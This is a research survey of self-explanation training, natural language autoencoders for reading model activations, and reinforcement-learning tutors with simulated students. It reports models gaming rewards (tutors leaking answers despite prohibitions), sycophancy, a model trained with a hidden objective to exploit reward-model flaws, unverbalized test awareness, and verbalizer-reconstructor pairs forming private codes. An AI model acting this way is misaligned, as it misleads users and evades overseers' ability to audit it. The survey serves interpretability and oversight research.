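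Training on the yes-or-no questions improved both models on new conversations, including some from a different source, and brought them close to Claude Opus 4.8's performance when it read the same conversations. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) had some success using reinforcement learning on similar questions. Models need this training because they can mispredict their own behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to a maths problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, but the model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

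Karvonen and colleagues gave the written explanations to five simulators of varying ability and asked the same yes-or-no questions. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak simulators but hurt the strong ones. The trained models confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. A weak simulator can gain from a rough guess, but a strong one can already work out a good deal from the conversation, so believing a false claim can hurt it more.

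In a test with planted opinions, users described a moral conflict and added their own verdict, and the smaller model agreed. When asked why, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had made no difference. Before training, it had cited the opinion 1% of the time in both. This suggests the model had learned to cite the user's opinion without learning to recognise when that opinion had affected its answer. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the answer and 31% of the cases where it had not.

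Karvonen and colleagues think their measure may understate the progress, because a correct explanation of a long conversation may not mention the edit. They trained the models to imitate reports by an investigator that had run the experiments, although the models had run none themselves. The training never penalized an explanation for misleading a simulator. A reward based on a strong simulator's predictions might discourage confident guesses, but they did not try one.

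### What made the favourable results easier

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used a simulator's predictions to train the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and had the simulator use the model's reasoning to predict how the model would answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Training then favoured the successful version over the original.

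In one example, a woman asked whether it was really a big deal to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. The prompt added that the user thought it was not. Before training, the model agreed and gave no weight to the user's opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, so it was as sycophantic as before but readers could now tell from what it wrote.

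With cues like this, the training raised the monitoring score by about 35 points. The score combines the simulator's accuracy on cues that mattered with its accuracy on cues that did not. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential cues the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

Rewriting also took two hours to reach a score that reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach. Reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the model happens to write, so if the model never mentions a cue, there is nothing to reward.

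When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with more general changes to the question, the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from more helpful reasoning. Cues that argued against an option also remained difficult.

| Study | Behaviour to explain | Change in the test | Effect of the explanations |
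|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A choice between two answers about a structured case | One or two listed features | 11–37% of the possible gain, without training |
| Hase and Potts, with cues | A choice between two answers | Removing a planted cue | About 35 points better after training |
| Hase and Potts, without cues | A choice between two answers | A related question | About 2 points better after training |
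| Karvonen and colleagues | Odd behaviour, mostly in real conversations | An edit the investigator thought might matter | Training helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones |

Much of the difference is probably due to the number of possible causes. A model explaining a planted cue only has to report whether the cue mattered, and a patient's description has few features. The function randomNum was in a 50-line script, and any of those lines might have caused the error. The edits in the August study were also harder to judge, because even those that had no effect had seemed promising to the investigator.

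The predictors differed too. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not the most capable models available, and the August study found that weak simulators were the ones that benefited. More capable predictors might have gained less, or extracted more from the same text. A simulator can also make its prediction without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human predictors as well as models.

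### Whether a model is the best judge of itself

A model might explain itself well because it has access to its own workings, or because it has learned how such models usually behave. Mayne and colleagues found some sign that such access helps. The gain from a model's own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the gain from explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer.

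Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when they asked models to predict their own general tendencies, such as how often they would give in to a user's objections. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Explaining one answer already given is a different task from predicting a tendency, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The rules about refusals also predict tendencies, and they did so poorly before training.

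Karvonen and colleagues compared self-explanation with explanation by another model more directly, by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did, and tools that describe a model's internal activations did not help an outside predictor. If an outside model can do equally well on other tasks, developers could train it to give the explanations and leave the behaviour of the model being explained unchanged.

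## Explaining a model's internal activations by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in English, were among the tools that failed to help an outside predictor in the August study. An activation is the list of numbers a language model computes at one of its layers for one position in a text. These numbers can contain information that never appears in the model's answer, such as a guess about who the user is, so people who check models for hidden problems want to be able to read them.

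*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, trained at Anthropic without labels for what any activation means. One model, the *verbalizer*, writes a description of an activation. A second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to recover the original numbers from that description alone. If it comes close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

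During training, the explainee is therefore the reconstructor, and its error is the feedback. It learns alongside the explainer, as the model listener did in the bird photograph example. Human readers see the descriptions only after training, so their misunderstandings don't change the verbalizer. The method relies on the assumption that text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activations will also inform a person.

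### Training the pair

Both models begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produces the activation. The verbalizer's prompt contains the activation in place of a word. The copy was never trained on prompts like this and at first writes nonsense, so the researchers gave both models a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

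The next stage drops Claude's descriptions and trains both models to reduce the reconstruction error:

L = E[‖h − ĥ(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, ĥ(z) is the reconstruction, and the double bars measure the distance between h and ĥ(z). The researchers report reconstruction quality as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

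Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one contained only two, 0.6 and 0.8, and the verbalizer wrote three descriptions of it:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward | Compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.37 |

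GRPO, which the researchers used for open models, would make A more likely and C less likely. In practice, they also applied a logarithm to the reward. The reconstructor learns to predict the true activation from the same descriptions.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because its output changes smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust them. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample. It writes either "rabbit" or "mouse", and there is no slightly different word in between through which to trace the error. Training therefore needs a *policy gradient*, which works on the probabilities of the words instead:

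∇E[r] = E[r ∇ ln p(z | h)]

Here r is the reward and p(z | h) is the verbalizer's probability of generating the text z. The update requires only a score for each text, so the reconstructor can provide that score while held fixed during each update.

The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start provides a readable style, and a penalty for drifting away helps preserve it.

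### What auditors learned from the text

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began to suspect a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from the descriptions, because the researchers could check their suspicion against the data.

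They also tested whether the descriptions reflected anything the model used. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", though the intended change worked only about half the time.

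In another study, the researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 4% of real coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate.

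Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but do not accept that these results show it is a belief about being tested. A state that registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. Similarly, they argue that if an edited description changes the model's behaviour, the activation has some causal connection to that behaviour, but it could represent an instruction or a tendency as easily as a belief.

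Anthropic's researchers also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a model with a hidden objective. The model had been trained on documents describing a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, and it had learned to exploit those supposed flaws. Agents with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so some of what it wrote may have come from traces of the documents in its own weights rather than from the activation.

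### Useful text with false details

A description can identify the topic correctly but get almost every other detail wrong. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly referred to someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then included two other invented names.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such *confabulation* is. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge model that read only the descriptions classified properties of the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at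 least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contained plenty of useful information, even though most of their individual claims were unreliable.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports better figures for Anthropic's own NLA for Opus 4.6. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named things and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes, and putting more trust in claims that recur at several positions in the text, because those claims were more often true.

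They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. These studies used different models and judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable in any of them.

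Zhang and Turner also had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, an NLA that started from these descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Its FVE may have stayed high because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA whose warm start included only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The false claims may also have been related to the true topic in ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

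### Picking the true account from a line-up

Training rewards a description for helping to recover one activation, whether or not the description rules out false accounts of that activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested the difference between these two properties using 40 real conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

Each set contained the verbalizer's own explanation of an activation and up to eight others. The reconstructor turned each explanation into an activation and ranked the explanations by how close their reconstructed activations were to the original.

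The correct account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model rewrite the correct account so that one, two or four of its claims became false while the text stayed fluent. The original won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these altered versions. With one claim changed, it won 60.2% (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), which is consistent with chance.

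Changing a single claim in an account to make it false, for example by replacing only "trademark" with "copyright", increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

One weakness of the test is that it assumes the verbalizer's own account was true. Lek and colleagues evaluated a released NLA for the same model and found that 92.6% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and no judge could do much better than chance at those.

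The result is also better evidence about the reward than about human readers. Someone reading the conversation would see immediately that it was about trademarks. They could not check a claim about what the model was planning this way, and an NLA would be most useful for such claims. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for distinguishing true accounts from competing false ones, but has not trained an NLA with one.

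### Words that only the partner can use

Training the verbalizer and reconstructor together could also lead them to develop a private code, the same risk as with the speaker and listener for the bird photographs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) looked for such codes in small models trained on made-up stories. All the stories came from one fill-in template, so the correct description was always known.

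In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer's description placed her at a market with a mirror. Dingeto replaced individual words in the description to see which ones the reconstruction depended on. Replacing "Mia", which was correct, made almost no difference, but replacing "mirror", which was false, lowered the reconstruction score by 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reconstructor had apparently learned to use "mirror" as a signal for something else.

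Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. Dingeto detected them with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on the verbalizer's words 53% to 89% of the time, and the independent one only 8% to 23%. Both reconstructors still depended on true claims. An independent reconstructor is therefore a good way to check for codes, but Dingeto did not train a verbalizer with it.

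The released NLAs don't seem to have this problem to the same extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating the NLAs' descriptions into French caused only a small drop in FVE. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, and the typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from another activation's description, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%.

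Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some real dependence. But paraphrasing the text preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words left only 4%. The reconstructor was using the text's general meaning, so a wrong name or date carried little penalty.

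Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not solve this. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, but its individual claims did no better on the separate check.

### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to predict. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a description narrows this to left or right. The description is informative, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. A reconstructor that has to predict one direction has the same expected error with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

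*Flow-NLA* trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. The reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, a description that rules out "up" helps the reconstructor make a better estimate. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its text helps the reconstructor at many levels of noise.

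| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Same, Flow-NLA | Correct classifications from the text, standard training | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more reliable without making them much less useful, and reduced writing defects on all three models. But most claims were still unsupported, because the new reward doesn't check them against the source either. On two of the models, the descriptions were also slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

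### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model being explained, as behaviour training does in Self-CTRL. During training, small predictors use the model's activations to predict chosen facts, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text. Their errors count towards the model's loss, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to predict from its activations.

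With the made-up stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The model's ability to predict text barely declined. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, the improvement was only partial, with about 45% of the words the verbalizer named having appeared in the text, up from 6% without RECAP.

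A *probe*, a simple program trained to read one kind of fact from an activation, did better than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. Dingeto then replaced true words with false ones, choosing whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. The probe still ranked the true claim higher 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time, about chance, without it. For facts that a developer has chosen in advance, checking the description with a probe is better than trusting the reconstruction score.

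That condition is a serious limit. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set, but an NLA is attractive partly because it can suggest something nobody thought to look for, like the fault behind the answers in Russian. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. And a fact can be easy to read from an activation without affecting what the model does.

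### More input and a short lesson in accuracy

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested NLAs on tasks closer to an auditor's work. Some required information that Qwen3-8B seemed to have but could not report well, such as a blog author's age group, when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions than from the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, so a capable reader may gain less from the descriptions.

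Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 training steps, they also had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Together, the changes improved results on most tests. Those last steps made claims about the text substantially more accurate, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had planted in the model.

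Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked badly, because the verbalizer made fewer false claims by becoming vague. The standard NLA described an announcement about Korean language courses as coming from Berkeley and Loyola, even though the announcement offered Cornell gift cards as prizes. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described it only as an "academic event or presentation announcement," probably at a university.

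An NLA writes hundreds of words for a single activation. To have it write less, they also tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text, so that one description covers the whole stretch. This helped reveal when Qwen had made up a result, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

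Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps, but by step 500 the NLAs had become worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these scores fell because the verbalizer had replaced information useful to an auditor with details more useful to the reconstructor. Scores for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat, perhaps because one activation contains little about what the model would have done without the hint.

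## Learning over a whole conversation with simulated students

An NLA's reconstructor gets one description and cannot reply. Researchers have trained language models to tutor using whole dialogues, in which the student answers, makes mistakes and tries again. The student is usually another language model, because training takes thousands of conversations.

A tutor also has a different aim from most of the explainers discussed so far. Someone who asks why a program labelled a photograph a spider wants the reason, and the explainer should give it. A student with a maths problem needs to learn to solve the next one alone, so a tutor may know the answer and hold it back. Education researchers call the problem of deciding how much to help the assistance dilemma. With too little help the student gets stuck, and with too much the tutor does the work. Language models tend to help too much. In *From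 Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was prompted to act as a tutor and gave away the solution in 35% of the dialogues tested.

### A dialogue as a decision process

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act like a student, and training never changed it. They wrote the dialogue as a Markov decision process:

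- The *state* is everything the two models have said so far.
- The *action* is the tutor's next message.
- The *transition* adds the student's reply to the conversation. The student model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different replies.
- The *reward* is a single number at the end of the dialogue.

The Markov assumption is more reasonable here than with a person. A fixed language model has no memory beyond its input text, so the transcript contains all the information available about the simulated student's current state. A child's answers might also depend on tiredness or memories of last week's lesson, which the transcript would not show.

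Each problem had one numerical answer, and Llama could solve it unaided between 1% and 60% of the time. In about half the dialogues the student opened with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor spoke first. After at most 16 messages, the student model wrote eight solutions to the same problem with the conversation still in its context. The solve rate, r(sol), is the share of these solutions that were correct.

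A judge model then read the conversation four times, twice to check whether the tutor had given too much away and twice to check its style, such as whether it let the student do most of the talking. The teaching score r(ped) is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The full reward is:

r = r(sol) + λ(r(ped) − 1)

Therefore, only rejected dialogues lose λ. The researchers used GRPO, with eight dialogues per problem. Every message in a dialogue gets the same credit, so a good question in a dialogue that goes badly becomes less likely too. One training run covered about 2,000 problems, or 16,000 dialogues, and cost about $400.

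### Earning the reward by giving the answer away

In one test problem, someone means to press the x² key on a calculator but presses √x and gets 9. The task is to find the answer they should have gotten. They entered 81, so the answer is 81², or 6561.

Suppose one tutor states this solution, and the student model copies it correctly all eight times. Another tutor asks which number has a square root of 9 and leaves the rest to the student, who gets five of eight solutions right.

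| Tutor's approach | Solve rate | Judges | Reward with λ = 0 | With λ = 0.25 | With λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the solution | 1 | Reject | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Asks a question | 0.625 | Accept | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

With these invented figures, stating the solution pays better until λ passes 0.375. The trained tutors behaved in much the same way:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points | Dialogues that gave the solution away |
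|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The tutor's prompt prohibited revealing the answer, but with λ at 0 the tutor learned to reveal it anyway. Some tutors with low penalties also split the work into questions as small as "2+3=?". A higher penalty generally reduced leaks but also lowered the solve rate somewhat. However, the tutor with λ at 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ at 1.0, so chance in training probably accounts for some of the differences.

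The success reward helped, since a tutor trained on the judges' verdicts alone rarely leaked the answer but raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points. Practising on live dialogues also seems to have helped. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogues that the judges had accepted raised the solve rate by 8.9 points and left the leak rate at 36.0%. A form of DPO for whole conversations raised the solve rate by 16.4 points, with a leak rate of 35.6%.

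Neither kind of judging checked whether the tutor was right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue about the calculator problem as an example of good guidance by the tutor with λ at 0.75. The tutor asks questions and encourages the student, but it congratulates them on reaching 81, which is the number they entered, not the answer. Only the solve rate could have penalized this dialogue.

### Testing the student on a different problem

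As long as the student can copy from the conversation, the penalty has to outweigh a reward for telling. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that copying would not help. Their tutor, EDUARDO, earns its reward under three conditions:

1. The student model takes the test on a variant of the problem. If the mistaken key had shown 4, for instance, the number entered would have been 16 and the right answer 256.
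2. During the test, a placeholder replaces each of the tutor's messages, so the student can reuse only what it wrote itself. Otherwise it could follow the tutor's worked solution and swap in the new numbers.
3. If the tutor says anything false or hands over the solution, the dialogue gets a fixed penalty, however well the student does.

When the student improves, the base reward is the student's gain on the variant, normalized in the same way as the simulatability gain for self-explanations. Long messages and long hidden reasoning reduce the reward somewhat.

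The first two conditions were not enough to keep the model from giving away solutions, even though knowing that the answer is 6561 doesn't help a student find 256. A version trained without the third condition gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the full method, and the student's gain was nearly the same (0.23 against 0.25). Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, with a model of 4 billion parameters. The 30-point difference in how often the solution was given away is probably real, but the smaller differences in their comparison may not be.

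They also retested the 2025 tutor, which gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the same Qwen model before training. The 2025 paper had reported 29.3% for the untrained model, so leak rates from studies with different judges and problems are not comparable. Even these two tutors produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while tutors the researchers considered competent produced gains of 0.19 to 0.29. Much of the gain therefore came from the student model's own attempts.

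The reward isn't based on any particular teaching technique, so the techniques that a tutor picks up show which ones raise the reward. In the largest EDUARDO model, requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The model also stopped assigning independent work. Independent work benefits a student over several problems, but each training dialogue ended after one. The benefit came after the final reward, so even a discount factor of 1 would not include it.

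### Rewarding the next reply

A tutor can also learn from a prediction about the student's next message, which makes it easier to tell which of the tutor's messages helped. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected several possible tutor messages for the same point in a dialogue, from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller models. A predictor estimated the chance y that the student would respond correctly to each message. GPT-4o scored each message against a teaching rubric, and the researchers rescaled that score to a number r between 0 and 1. The total score was ½y + ½r, and any two messages whose totals differed by more than 0.1 became a preference pair for DPO.

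In one dialogue, a student is working on a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has forgotten to subtract what Chloe paid for them. The table shows three possible replies, the last from the trained tutor.

| Source | Reply | Predicted chance of a correct response | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Mentions the cost and says to try again | 0.33 | 4 |
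| GPT-4o | Works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 10 |
| Trained tutor | Asks for $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 |

The last two replies have totals of 0.92 and about 0.80, so a pair like this would teach the tutor to prefer the smaller question. On the test set, the trained tutor, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged a predicted correctness of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for the same Llama model trained only to imitate GPT-4o, and 0.45 for human tutors. The trained tutor's rubric score of 9.37 was almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40.

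Asking for 50 divided by 2 may help a confused student, but it is also close to the "2+3=?" that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues counted as a shortcut. A reward for the next reply can't distinguish a helpful question from a shortcut, because an easy question earns the reward whether or not the student later understands the problem. The rubric only checks that the tutor withholds the final answer. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor's questions usually required more than simple arithmetic, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

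The improvement from 0.49 to 0.65 is on the same measure the tutor trained on. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, the predictor rates the correct one as more likely to be correct about 76% of the time. It learned from dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the students. Two university students compared the messages and ranked the trained tutor's as the most likely to get a correct response, but they hardly agreed with each other (Kendall's τ = 0.06).

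### Several scores for one dialogue

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the tutor a more varied student and a more detailed reward. Its simulator keeps a student's knowledge separate from their habits. It first breaks a problem into pieces of knowledge and records which ones depend on others. For the calculator problem, these might be that squaring undoes a square root, and how to square 81. After every exchange, the simulator updates how well the student has mastered each piece. Five other traits, including perseverance and attention, stay fixed. The simulator uses all this to choose what the student does next, such as attempt an answer, ask for help or wander off the subject, and then writes the reply. These students have some understanding for a tutor to improve, unlike the simulated Neville who learned Quarto.

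A judge model reads the finished dialogue and scores it on eight dimensions: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, keeping the mental load manageable, asking guiding questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutor never finishes the lesson, every score is zero. Training compares eight dialogues about the same problem, each starting with the same student.

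To keep the dimension with the widest spread from dominating, PEARL subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread before averaging over the dimensions. The drawback is that a small difference on one dimension can cancel a large difference on another. Suppose a group has two dialogues. The first scores 0.9 for not leaking and 0.7 for emotional support, the second scores 0.1 and 0.9, and the other six scores are equal. The first dialogue's raw total is 0.6 higher. After normalization, each dialogue has +1 on one dimension and −1 on the other, so they tie even though the second gave away the answer and was only slightly more supportive. Designers could give leaks a larger weight, but PEARL weighted the dimensions equally by default.

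Reinforcement learning also lengthened the dialogues from about 7 rounds to more than 16, because more exchanges gave the tutor more chances to score. A small penalty for extra rounds brought them back to 6.9 rounds and slightly raised the average score.

With Gemini-3.1-Pro as the judge, PEARL averaged 84.2 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the Qwen model it started from, 85.7 for GPT-5.1 and 90.4 for Gemini-3-Flash. PEARL's training raised its score for not leaking the answer from 41.1 to 76.5, and its score for encouraging reflection from 37.0 to 82.6. Gemini-3.1-Pro is not an entirely independent judge, because a closely related Gemini model labelled the data used to train PEARL's reward model.

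Experienced teachers also compared dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred PEARL to its starting model in 64% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. Against GPT-5.1, they preferred PEARL in 38% and GPT-5.1 in 52%. PEARL's own reward model scored PEARL slightly higher than GPT-5.1, at 92.9 to 91.8. The reward model agreed well with teachers on a separate set of comparisons (82%), but a tutor trained against it will learn to raise its scores in particular, not necessarily to teach in the way teachers prefer.

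Chang and colleagues also tested PEARL on two simulators from earlier work, where it scored 11.0 and 14.9 points higher than its starting model. This suggests the tutor did not depend on the quirks of one simulated student. However, the scores again came from PEARL's reward model and measured the tutor's conduct rather than what the students could do afterwards.

### Rewarding one explanation

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, dispensed with the conversation. Their teacher model gets a problem together with its solution and writes a single explanation of how to get from one to the other. A student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probabilities that the student then assigns to text. In outline:

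reward = log-probability of the solution − λ × unexpectedness of the explanation

The first term is high if the explanation makes the correct solution seem likely to the student. By itself, it would reward a teacher for repeating the solution, the same shortcut that the dialogue tutors found. The second term discourages this. At each word, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the predictions of the teacher, who has seen the solution, with those of the student, who has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The more they differ, the lower the reward. In the calculator problem, a student who hasn't seen the solution would hardly expect an explanation to open with "6561", so that opening would lower the teacher's reward a lot. The step from 9 back to 81 lowers it less because it follows from the question. Both terms also give extra weight to the worst word, so one unexplained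 leap still lowers the reward noticeably in a long and otherwise clear explanation.

Here λ serves a different purpose from the penalty in the 2025 dialogue tutor. The teacher may state every step, as long as the student model could have predicted each one, and no judge decides whether the teacher has told too much.

The researchers tested the explanations by training new student models on them and then giving those students other problems. The baseline was a set of explanations that DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger than the teacher, had written and another model had tidied up.

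| Student | Average score before training | After DeepSeek-R1's explanations | After the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The scores are averages over three tests of mathematics and science. One test, the AIME, has only 30 problems, and the smaller student's lead there is a single problem. Cetin and colleagues found better evidence for the reward when they ranked 16 explanations of every problem by their reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89.

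These students learned, in the sense that training changed them and they then solved new problems without the teacher. None of the dialogue tutors passed such a test. But explanations that a language model can learn from after thousands of examples may be of little use to a person who reads only one. The teacher also can't adapt to its reader, because the student never replies.

### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

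The dialogue tutors all depend on simulated students who respond roughly as people would. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this against real online maths conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils. At each point in 382 test dialogues, a simulated student wrote the next reply based on the conversation so far, and the researchers compared it with the pupil's actual reply.

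Seven measures were used to compare the simulated student's replies with the real pupil's. Three recorded whether the replies made the same kind of move, whether both were right or both wrong, and, if the pupil was wrong, whether the simulated student made the same error. The other four covered the replies' meaning, their wording, what each implied about the pupil's growing knowledge, and how well the simulated reply led into the tutor's real next message.

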